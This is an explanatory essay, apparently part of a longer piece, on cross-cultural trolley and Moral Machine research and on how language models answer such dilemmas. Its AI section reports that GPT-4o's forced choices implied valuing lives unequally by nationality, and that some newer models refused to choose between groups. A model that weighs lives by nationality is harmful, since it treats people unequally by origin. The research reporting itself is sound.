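The reply's best evidence comes from a page that users could open after judging 13 crash scenarios. It had a slider for each of the nine attributes, such as one from a baby to an elderly person, with a midpoint for valuing both equally. The settings of 585,531 users leaned clearly towards sparing humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, swerving, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. Users also favoured equality on social status, although they had tended to spare people of higher status in the crash scenarios. The team suspects that those earlier choices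 reflected an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

Each of these sliders started roughly where the user's own crash answers implied, not at the midpoint, so someone who had spared the young more often had to move the slider to ask for equality. The team stresses that more than 99% of users moved at least one of the nine sliders, but the similar pattern among users who had moved the relevant slider is more convincing. However, the users had just judged 13 crashes in which features such as age were often the main difference between the victims. Bigman and Gray's participants had no such preparation, and their first study used more representative samples.

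Both sides found that people want cars to save more lives, and that they mostly prefer equal treatment on gender, fitness and status when they can ask for it. On those three, the forced choices may show only how people break a tie. The two sides disagree most about age, and Chinese and American visitors also differ more on age than on the number of lives or status. A person can consistently believe that a car should ignore age, but that it should save the child if it must choose by age. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that preferences may vary between cultures, but they surveyed nobody in China.

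People also endorse equal treatment more readily than they accept it for themselves. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies in which nearly 2,000 participants said a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put its passengers first. The article also suggests that many Moral Machine visitors might, with time to reflect, agree with the German experts whose advice led the transport ministry to rule out using age or gender in such dilemmas.

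### An average is not a majority

The AMCE averages over both people and crashes, so it combines how many people hold a preference with how often that preference decides their choices. A country can therefore have a positive AMCE even if most people there do not hold the preference.

Here are three imaginary countries of 100 people, each with almost the same result for age as China:

| Who lives there | Younger side spared | AMCE |
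|---|---|---|
| 100 people who each spare the young in 67% of crashes | 67% | 0.34 |
| 34 who always spare the young, 66 who ignore age | 67% | 0.34 |
| 40 who always spare the young, 60 who slightly favour the old | 67% | 0.34 |

In the third country, the 60 people look first at the traffic signals and other circumstances, which settle nine crashes in ten for them. These circumstances are random, so the young benefit half the time. Age decides only the remaining tenth, and there these people save the old. They therefore spare the young in 45% of crashes (0.9 × 50%). Together with the 40 who always do so, that makes:

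0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 45% = 67%

If asked directly, 60% of people in this country would save the old over the young, with everything else equal. The AMCE indicates the opposite preference because the 40% who strongly prefer saving the young outweigh the 60% who weakly prefer saving the old.

Researchers have found mixed groups like these in real data. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* describes an immigration experiment in which the average answers differed little between countries of origin, although strongly ethnocentric respondents may have preferred some origins to others. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) sorted respondents to an immigration experiment into groups by their answers. With two groups, the average effect of coming from Iraq was clearly negative in one of them.

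The opposite can happen too when many people share a weak preference. In Bigman and Gray's forced version, 87.7% would save women, but on the Moral Machine, even visitors from the countries that most favoured women spared them in only about 65% of crashes. The people and the questions differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that most visitors favoured women only slightly and let other features of the crash override that preference.

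Political scientists have argued about the problem because elections depend on majorities. The AMCE is still the right measure for some purposes. A carmaker, for example, could use it to estimate how often the public would make the same decision as its car. But the finding that Chinese visitors spared the younger side in 67% of crashes does not mean that 67% of Chinese people want to spare the young.

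The slider settings for age leaned towards the young, which suggests that the third imaginary country doesn't describe the world as a whole well. But the reply combines users from all countries, so it can't rule out such a pattern in China. The trolley percentages don't have this problem because each person in the data answered every case, so 58% in Switch means that 58 in every 100 Chinese participants chose to flip the switch.

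### Certain deaths and labelled victims

Every crash on the website has two possible outcomes, and visitors know exactly who will die in each, which is rarely true of real crashes. According to the South China Morning Post's *People in China want self-driving cars to protect passengers first*, the researchers admit that their scenarios assume a car can reliably tell a child from an adult and that everyone it hits will die. On Reddit, some visitors asked why the car couldn't simply stop.

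In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain that they deliberately left out the option of slowing down because it would have let people avoid the dilemma. They defend the simple scenarios as controlled experiments, since a realistic crash would involve so many factors that nobody could tell which one mattered. This is a good reason to use simple crashes when comparing countries, but the comparison might change if the outcomes were uncertain. Someone who would let one person die to save five may hesitate if the five have a fair chance of jumping clear, and Chinese and American respondents may differ in how much they hesitate.

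The trolley cases also require people to accept an unlikely story. In Footbridge, the website says that the large man is heavy enough to slow a runaway boxcar. Anyone who doubts this has a good reason not to push him, whatever their moral views. If Chinese visitors were more sceptical than Americans, they would appear more reluctant to sacrifice one person for five.

Critics also object that such crashes almost never happen. Awad and colleagues answer that the same trade-off arises in ordinary driving, which they call the statistical trolley problem. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist can leave more room on one side or the other, which shifts a little risk between its passengers and the cyclist. Over millions of miles, these small risks add up to deaths. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists under one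 program, and 1 passenger and 19 cyclists under another. Both programs would result in 20 deaths, so somebody has to decide which distribution is better.

The Moral Machine website didn't include this question, and the team describes its data only as a useful starting point for studying it. The closest measure was the choice between passengers and pedestrians, the only preference that reweighting noticeably changed among Americans. The team also says that the Moral Machine answers are not enough on their own to guide the programming of cars.

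### Would people give the same answers again?

In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Like the car crash dilemmas, these choices are about who gets priority. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and each session repeated the same six pairs of patients in a different layout. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals rarely changed their answers. In the second study, which had 82 participants, they gave their usual answer to such pairs at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, participants in both studies departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult.

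Sacrificial dilemmas seem to be similar. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

In a large sample, many of these changes cancel out, but they also pull the result towards 50%, because the larger camp has more people who can slip. If a share *q* of people really favour an action, and each answer is a slip with probability *f*, then:

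observed share = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Slips cannot explain why Chinese participants were so much less willing than Germans to flip the switch. The slip rate *f* would have to be 37.5% to turn a true 82% into 58%. About 47% of Chinese participants would then change their answer if researchers asked them twice, well over double the highest rate in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study.

Slips are a more plausible explanation for the gap on age. They multiply an AMCE by 1 − 2*f*, so if 14% of Chinese answers were slips and no American ones were, the same underlying preference would produce both the American AMCE of 0.49 and China's 0.35. That rate is within the range from the kidney studies. But if slips were equally frequent on every attribute, as random clicks would be, they would have weakened all the Chinese preferences by the same proportion, and that did not happen. Slips could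 therefore explain the gap only if Chinese visitors wavered mainly about age, most likely because they cared less about it.

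## Do trolley answers predict conduct or a wider concern for others?

Answers to trolley dilemmas only weakly predict what people do when the consequences are real, although Chinese and British students did differ in a small dilemma with real consequences, in the same direction as in the surveys. The answers are also a poor guide to how much someone cares about others in general, because a person can refuse to sacrifice one stranger and still care a great deal about the five who would die.

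### A ball, a switch and six meals

*Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) describes a laboratory trolley problem with meals at stake instead of lives. The participants, mainly students at the University of Leicester in England, read about children in a Ugandan orphanage and learned that the researchers had set aside money for one meal per child. A ball then rolled across a screen towards photos of five children, who would lose their meals if it hit them. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch to send it towards a sixth child instead. The researchers did deduct the lost meals from their donation.

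Of the 45 British participants, 80% clicked, compared with 49% of the 61 Chinese participants. Because the Western group was British, the result doesn't show how Americans would behave. The experiment was in English, and the software counted anyone who ran out of time as refusing, so the Chinese students might have clicked less often because they were slower or more confused. Among students from other countries who weren't native English speakers, 69% clicked, significantly more than among the Chinese, which makes this explanation less likely.

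In a second study, 55 British and 45 Chinese students read three stories in their own language, with no time limit, and said whether they would act.

| What was at stake | British who would act | Chinese who would act | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (first study, real) | 80% | 49% | 31 points |
| Meals (imagined) | 91% | 73% | 18 points |
| Lives, as in Switch | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Game-show prizes of £100 | 64% | 33% | 30 points |

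Gold and colleagues conclude that the cultural difference is larger when people stand to lose something less serious than their lives. If so, surveys about deaths may understate how much the two cultures differ on everyday trade-offs. But the groups were small, and the margin of error is about 18 points on the gap for lives and 19 on the gap for prizes, so chance could easily explain why one gap is wider than the other. Some people in both groups also refused to act in the game show because they thought nothing serious was at stake, not because they had a moral objection.

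British and Chinese participants differed more in what they said they would do than in what they thought was wrong. In the story about lives, 45% of the British and 36% of the Chinese said it would be morally wrong to pull the lever, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be why Moore and colleagues, who asked only how acceptable such acts were, found no significant difference between Chinese and American participants.

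Gawronski and Ng also found that wording matters when they combined several studies from the United States and Britain. People lean more towards doing nothing and give less weight to moral norms when they say what they *would* do than when they judge what is acceptable. In an ordinary trolley case, the first tendency makes people refuse more often and the second less often, so the two can cancel out and hide the effect of the wording.

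The Leicester study also makes fate a more plausible explanation for Chinese refusals. In the stories about meals and prizes, a common reason for refusing was having no right to decide. But in the story about lives, five of the 16 Chinese participants who refused mentioned fate, destiny or nature, and only three said they had no right. Chinese participants also agreed more strongly that it is best not to interfere with the natural course of events (4.5 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale). Across both nationalities, people who gave more fatalistic answers were less likely to say they would act (*r* = −0.32). But participants answered these questions after making their choices, and may have adjusted their stated beliefs to match.

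### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether answers to imaginary dilemmas predict a real choice. Students at Ghent University in Belgium first rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter told them that five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

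Of these students, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group of 83 students who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. Each extra point of approval on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.1 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one. The second figure was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no relationship. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. However, students who approved more of sacrifice had fewer doubts about their real decision and found it less uncomfortable.

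The study can't show that real choices are harder to predict than imagined ones. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life figure, which includes the 2.1 from the imagined version. The psychologists Evans and Brandt compared the two versions directly and found no significant difference. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the study was too small for that comparison. Many students may also have doubted that a shock would come. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that none would, although leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results.

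Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the students' ratings of acting and not acting in each dilemma. They subtracted one rating from the other, since a real choice is between the two. The difference predicted the real decision a little better, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (*p* = 0.077). They argue that the data don't support the claim that there is no relationship. Bostyn and Roets object that subtracting loses information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds neither acceptable. With either method, any link in this study was modest.

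Plunkett and Greene also think critics misunderstand the purpose of trolley dilemmas. They argue that the dilemmas are interesting because the same person approves of flipping the switch and disapproves of pushing the man, which reveals competing processes within one mind. They compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. Researchers can learn about vision from the illusion even though it doesn't predict how sharp anyone's eyesight is.

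This is a good defence of research on why people rank Switch above Footbridge, but a much weaker one of comparisons between Chinese and American percentages, which treat the dilemmas as a measure of how people differ. Even the contrast between versions may be clearer in people's judgements than in their actions. *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) reports that differences in moral judgement did not carry over into real-life decisions.

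There is also no simple way to correct survey percentages for the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. The Ghent students were more willing to act when the dilemma was real, while the Leicester students were less willing. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the kind of harm may matter. In the Leicester study, the Ugandan children could only lose a meal that the experiment had offered, weeks later and on another continent, whereas the mice in the Ghent study were in the room and seemed about to suffer.

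### Shocking people and destroying money

Later experiments found a somewhat clearer link. In the two studies reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people would receive a painful electric shock or a third person would instead. The shocks were real, though the recipients were working with the researchers. Answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, according to the paper's abstract. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

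Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This is consistent with two-thirds of people repeating their choice, because if about 80% picked the more popular option each time, two unrelated decisions would differ in only 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If a real choice doesn't predict the next one a few minutes later, a questionnaire is unlikely to do much better.

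Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonus payments. The 301 participants could let the trolley destroy the payments on the main track or divert it towards those on a side track, while their own dollar was safe. All had answered imaginary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier, and those who had consistently saved the larger number of people were more likely to save the larger number of payments. Losing a dollar is very different from being killed, but trolley answers do seem to reflect something lasting about a person.

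None of these later experiments compared Chinese and American participants. They make it unlikely that the survey answers are unrelated to conduct, but they don't show how much the two populations would differ in a real emergency.

### When the chooser is at risk

The bystander in a trolley dilemma is never in danger, so the answers can't show whether people value their own lives more than other people's. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report that people approve of self-driving cars that save the most lives, but would rather ride in one that protects them.

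People may sincerely believe that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, and still not want to ride in a car that would sacrifice them. The Moral Machine asked its visitors to judge as outside observers. We therefore can't infer which cars Chinese people would buy from Chinese visitors' near-indifference between saving passengers and saving pedestrians, and the same is true of Americans' answers.

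### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

*Beyond sacrificial harm* (2018), by Kahane and colleagues, separates two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm is a willingness to harm some people in order to help more people. Impartial beneficence is an equal concern for everyone's welfare. Someone who gives half her income to distant strangers but would never push the man is high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm. A callous person who would push him without hesitation may be the reverse.

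Trolley dilemmas mostly measure instrumental harm. In a 2015 paper, Kahane and colleagues argued that accepting the sacrifice does not reflect impartial concern for the greater good. Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 with a paper called *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. Plunkett and Greene cite it as showing that such answers also reflect a wish to help others. (Greene was one of its authors.)

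The two claims are easier to reconcile than they sound, because a single answer can combine concern for the outcome with a dislike of causing harm. Conway and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to separate them. It compares ordinary dilemmas with stories in which the harm would do more damage than it prevents. Suppose that people go by the outcome with probability *U*. When they don't, they refuse to do harm with probability *D*. Then:

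share accepting a worthwhile sacrifice = 1 − (1 − *U*) × *D*

share refusing a pointless one = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

The table uses invented values of *U* and *D* to show two ways to get the Moral Machine website's figures for Switch, 82% in Germany and 58% in China.

| | *U* | *D* | Accept a worthwhile sacrifice | Refuse a pointless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal concern for outcomes** | | | | |
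| Germany | 0.4 | 0.3 | 82% | 58% |
| China | 0.4 | 0.7 | 58% | 82% |
| **Equal dislike of causing harm** | | | | |
| Germany | 0.7 | 0.6 | 82% | 88% |
| China | 0.3 | 0.6 | 58% | 72% |

In the first pair, Chinese participants care about outcomes as much as Germans do and only dislike causing harm more. In the second, they care less about outcomes. We can't tell from answers to Switch which is true, but we could from answers about pointless harm, because the Chinese participants would refuse it more often than the Germans in the first pair and less often in the second.

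Research on personality also suggests that compassionate people may refuse to sacrifice one person more often while caring just as much about the five. Among the Ghent students, those who approved more of sacrifice in the imaginary dilemmas scored slightly lower on empathic concern (*r* = −0.14). Gawronski and Ng describe four studies of Americans in which people with more empathic concern gave more weight to moral norms, but no more or less weight to consequences.

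Only 32% of Chinese participants would push the man, but this is therefore weak evidence that they have little concern for the many. It is better evidence that they are reluctant to harm someone as a means of helping others, though their refusals could also partly reflect the other motives, such as a belief in fate.

Conway and Kahane still disagree about how useful the dilemmas are, but less than the titles of their papers suggest. In the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway accepts that dilemmas don't reveal whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists. He defends the dilemmas as a way to study the psychological processes behind moral judgement. Kahane replies that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolley cases.

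### Concern for people not yet born

Surveys can also ask about concern for others without involving a sacrifice. Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, asked 3,619 people in seven countries, including 494 Americans and 498 Chinese, what people today owe to future generations. Respondents rated twelve principles, which the researchers scored from 0 to 6. Three of them are close to the ideas behind the trolley debate:

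| Principle | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.65 | 4.86 |
| Love future generations and promote their well-being | 4.88 | 5.22 |
| Avoid harming future people | 4.95 | 4.90 |
| Average of all twelve principles | 4.77 | 4.99 |

Chinese respondents gave slightly higher ratings overall, including to the utilitarian principle in the first row. Avoiding harm ranked first of the twelve in the United States but eighth in China. We would not expect this if Chinese people refuse to sacrifice the one because they are more opposed to every kind of harm. But damaging the world that future people will inherit is very different from pushing a man off a bridge, so a person could easily feel strongly about only one of them.

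The two samples were also very different. About 85% of the Chinese respondents had a degree, compared with 33% of the Americans, and 92% lived in a city, compared with 36% of the Americans. Only two of the Chinese respondents were 65 or older, while more than a fifth of the Americans were. Hiromitsu and colleagues combined the principles into two overall scores, one for preserving the world and one for sharing its benefits fairly. After they adjusted for age, education, city living and other traits, China did not differ significantly from the United States on either score.

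Agreeing with a principle also requires no sacrifice. Survey respondents could select which of the twelve principles would be persuasive if a government used them to justify a tax rise to fight climate change, and 332 selected none. Many of them had rated the principles highly. When they explained their answer, 18% mentioned tax, compared with 3% of other respondents. High ratings for future people's welfare are therefore no better than trolley answers at showing what Chinese or American respondents would give up for others.

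## Do AI models answer like Chinese or American respondents?

On general value surveys, AI models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, even if a Chinese company built them or the questions are in Chinese. The results are less clear for the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In the largest multilingual test, every model differed from people by more than Chinese and American respondents seem to differ from each other. Switching the prompt to Chinese changes a model's answers but doesn't reliably bring them closer to those of Chinese people.

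The models in these studies are large language models. Companies train these programs on huge amounts of text, and they write a reply to the text they receive, which is called the prompt.

### From pictures to prompts

To test a language model on the Moral Machine, researchers use software to generate thousands of crashes with random features, describe each one in words, and ask the model which group the car should save. They then calculate AMCEs from the answers, as Awad and colleagues did for people. Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024) was the first study of this kind, and it used English prompts. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes one of the larger studies that soon followed, in which bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested 52 models and found that the larger ones were closer to people's overall preferences.

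Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 versions of models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 crashes. He then measured how far its nine AMCEs (*m*) were from the worldwide human ones (*h*):

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

A model's distance from the human average fell as its size grew, roughly as size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

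A model can be closer to the human average without being closer to every country. On age, the worldwide average equals the American figure, so a model that matched it perfectly would spare the young as often as Americans did and more often than Chinese visitors did.

A model's percentages also mean something different from a country's. If Chinese visitors spared the younger side in 67% of crashes, that split partly reflects disagreement between people. If a single model does so 67% of the time, its answers vary because of the details of the crashes or because of chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random.

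### Nineteen models in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI models' answers depend on the language of the question. They wrote 460 short crash stories in English and used Google Translate to produce versions in other languages, covering 107 languages including English. They presented each story in two orders, for example with the boy first or the elderly man first, which made 98,440 prompts. Despite the paper's title, the stories are priority choices, about whom to save.

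The team changed the Moral Machine's design in two ways to get usable answers. It left out swerving, because the word itself influenced the models. It also started each answer ("it should save...") for the model to complete, because many models refuse to choose between human lives. Refusals were more common in newer models, which readily chose humans over pets but avoided choosing between men and women.

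The team's measure of misalignment works like Takemoto's distance, but it uses shares of choices instead of AMCEs and covers only six attributes: species, gender, fitness, status, age and number. It runs from 0, a perfect match with people, to √6 (about 2.45). Llama 3.1 70B, made by the American company Meta, did best of the 19 models with a score of 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.81, and its GPT-4o Mini came last with 1.45, largely because it almost always chose the same side, such as sparing humans over pets every time.

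Chinese and American visitors are an estimated 0.09 apart on the same scale, based on gaps of about five percentage points on number, seven on age and one or two on status. Even if the two countries also differed by the maximum possible 20, 15 and 10 points on pets, gender and fitness, the distance would be only 0.28, about half the best model's distance from people. Whether a model is "Chinese" or "American" therefore concerns a fairly small part of its answers.

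Jin and colleagues give average shares for the Llama models, which can be compared with the human shares. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Share of choices favouring | The larger group | The younger side | People of higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American visitors | 76% | 74% | 68% |
| Chinese visitors | 71% | 67% | 66% |
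| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 76% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 77% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80% | 69% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 79% | 48% | 68% |

All six models are closer to the Americans than to the Chinese in how often they spare the larger group, and most spare it more often than either. On age, the two best-aligned models are close to the Americans, while the three smallest favour the young less than Chinese visitors did. The share of choices in which a model spared the young varies by 30 points across the six, about four times the gap between the two countries, even though one company made them all. Llama 3.1 70B is furthest from people on gender. It spared women in 85% of choices, while even the visitors who most favoured women spared them only about 65% of the time.

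Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English, so its answers in Chinese were closer to human answers. Poor translation is unlikely to have distorted the Chinese result much, since raters gave the simplified Chinese text an average of 4.6 out of 5. But the misalignment scores don't show whether the model's answers in Chinese were closer to those of Chinese people than to those of Americans. Jin and colleagues map misalignment by country but don't give figures for China or the United States.

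They also sorted the languages into four groups according to each model's answers. If the language of a prompt brought out the values of its speakers, Chinese, Japanese and Korean should often be in the same group. With GPT-4, they were in three different groups: Chinese with German and French, Japanese with English, and Korean with Bengali and Persian. With Llama 3.1 70B, Chinese and English were in the same group.

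### Whom should a robot help first?

Ng and Kasneci asked more directly whether models reproduce the differences between countries. They imagined a language model controlling a robot that must decide whom to help first. In one scenario, a hotel is on fire and the robot can lead out either three wheelchair users or one. In others, it must choose between comforting a child and comforting a grandparent overnight, or between giving a rehabilitation session to a chief executive and giving it to a homeless patient. The scenarios don't necessarily involve deaths, but the choices match three of the Moral Machine's attributes: number, age and status.

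The researchers tested GPT-4o, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the French Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They gave each model nine scenarios in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which represented the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They used four prompt styles and ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

Ng and Kasneci didn't expect a robot to choose the larger group exactly as often as Moral Machine visitors had. They looked only at the order of the countries. American visitors favoured the larger group most, followed by Mexican, Chinese and Japanese ones, so a model that tracks these differences should choose it most often in English and least often in Japanese. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two such orders. Four countries make six pairs, and:

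τ = (pairs in the human order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose a model chose the larger group 90% of the time in English, 80% in Spanish, 85% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Only Spanish and Chinese are in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. A model that always chose the larger group would get 0, because all six pairs of languages would be tied.

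Over all 864 pairs, τ was 0.086, which means the models put only about 74 more pairs in the human order than in the reverse order. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored −0.051, so its origin did not help it distinguish China from the other three countries.

Ties are one reason for the low score. Ng and Kasneci divided the results into cells, each containing one model's 100 answers to one scenario in one language and one prompt style. In the choices between many and few, 48.4% of the cells showed no net difference between the countries, usually because the model chose the larger group every time. This happened in 69% of cells for the burning hotel but only 23% for a therapy session with dementia patients.

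The table compares the 144 English cells with the 144 Chinese ones. The "usual option" is the one people in all four countries lean towards: the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status.

| How the cell compared with the other countries | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the human order, usual option | 44 | 27 |
| Mostly in the human order, opposite option | 12 | 26 |
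| No net difference | 41 | 44 |
| Mostly in the reverse order, usual option | 23 | 40 |
| Other failures, opposite option | 24 | 7 |

The models placed the two countries in the human order about equally often in English (56 cells) and Chinese (53 cells), counting the first two rows together. Ng and Kasneci conclude that models do much better in English than in Chinese because they count only the first row as good calibration. In Chinese, the models more often exaggerated the difference between the countries. Chinese visitors favoured the usual option only somewhat less than Americans did, but the models often switched to the opposite one.

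The scenario could matter more than the country. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 cells. When a young jobless adult and an older adult with chronic needs competed for help with a welfare application, they leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16. Each combination of attribute and setting had only one scenario, so a detail such as the chronic needs could easily have changed the result.

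Another weakness is that the usual option always came first. Ng and Kasneci checked for bias towards the first option by lowering all the models' shares for that option by the same amount, which barely changed τ. But a uniform reduction can hardly change the order of the countries, so the check can't rule out a bias that is stronger in some languages than in others.

Telling a model that it was in China or the United States and served local people did not change τ overall. Also asking it to reason step by step lowered τ to −0.079. Adding examples of how people in the country tend to choose raised τ to 0.319, though these examples partly gave away the answer. Even with the examples, the models' answers became worse at tracking the countries' preferences for sparing more people.

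### Chinese and American models on value surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. It used two surveys, neither of which is a trolley test. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them. One statement is about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The second survey consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified.

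They compared the pattern of each model's ratings with each person's, after removing any general tendency to rate high or low. Their similarity measure then works like a correlation, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

All 20 models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the average similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans, even though the researchers compared Chinese people with the models' answers in Chinese. Having a Chinese developer reduced this gap by only about 0.03. Across all conditions, similarity rose by 0.042 when the language of the survey matched a person's nationality. It rose by 0.038 when the prompt gave the model that nationality, for example by telling the model it was a Chinese national. The effects on the other survey were even smaller.

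A few topics account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. They also gave higher ratings to statements about caring for others. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the models learned these values from mostly English internet text and from later training to be harmless. Some Chinese models may also have learned from the output of American ones.

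On the Moral Foundations survey, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' American lean there may therefore partly reflect greater variety among the Chinese respondents. However, Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned American much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

These surveys can't show whether a model would divert a trolley. Someone's opinion of divorce is a poor guide to whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, and a model with American views on sex could still answer the Switch dilemma as Chinese respondents do.

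The language of a survey also has only a weak effect on newer models' answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese Qwen3. They measured how far each model's English answers were from those of people in 13 countries, and whether four kinds of prompt brought the answers closer. The table shows the average reduction in distance. Negative values mean the answers moved further away.

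| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

Translating the question did not help any of these three models. Asking for a prediction helped GPT-5.4 most, but removed only about a fifth of the original distance of 0.34. China was among the countries for which such prompts worked best, probably because Chinese answers differ from the models' usual ones in well-known ways. The models did worse on less familiar differences. GPT-5.4, for example, missed how much Chinese people trust their institutions. Even a model that predicts Chinese opinion well may not act on Chinese values when nobody mentions China.

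*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the trolley cases. In it, 13 models, including some from 2026 such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, judged whether actions in moral dilemmas were permissible. On one set of dilemmas, the models' agreement with native speakers of each language was 0.75 in English and 0.62 in Chinese, where 1 is perfect. On another set, written and judged in Chinese, the models did no better in Chinese than in English.

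The researchers also had a second model classify the reasoning that Qwen3.5 27B wrote. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in both English and Chinese. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that people in China accept the sacrifice in trolley dilemmas less often than Americans, because an explanation that mentions consequences can still end in a refusal, and these dilemmas were not limited to sacrificing one person for several.

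### Trading lives between countries

The Moral Machine never told its visitors where the people in a crash came from, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes, some of which involved saving lives in different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in the United States was worth less than one in China. This preference is separate from whether a model holds American values, since a model can share American opinions on divorce and still favour Chinese lives.

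The method works backwards from choices to values. It gives each outcome a utility *μ*, which is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome, and a spread *σ*, which allows for inconsistency. In the standard version:

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ[(*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)]

Here Φ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% if the utilities are equal. Researchers can compare the utilities to estimate an exchange rate, such as how many lives in one country count as much as one life in another.

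These exchange rates have the same problem as the Moral Machine's results, because both come from forced choices. When other researchers let GPT-4o select a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants likewise chose equal treatment when they could. Rewording the question to make the trade clearer also greatly weakened the model's preferences between nationalities.

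*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the context of the question. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included saving a life in each of seven world regions. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times the lowest.

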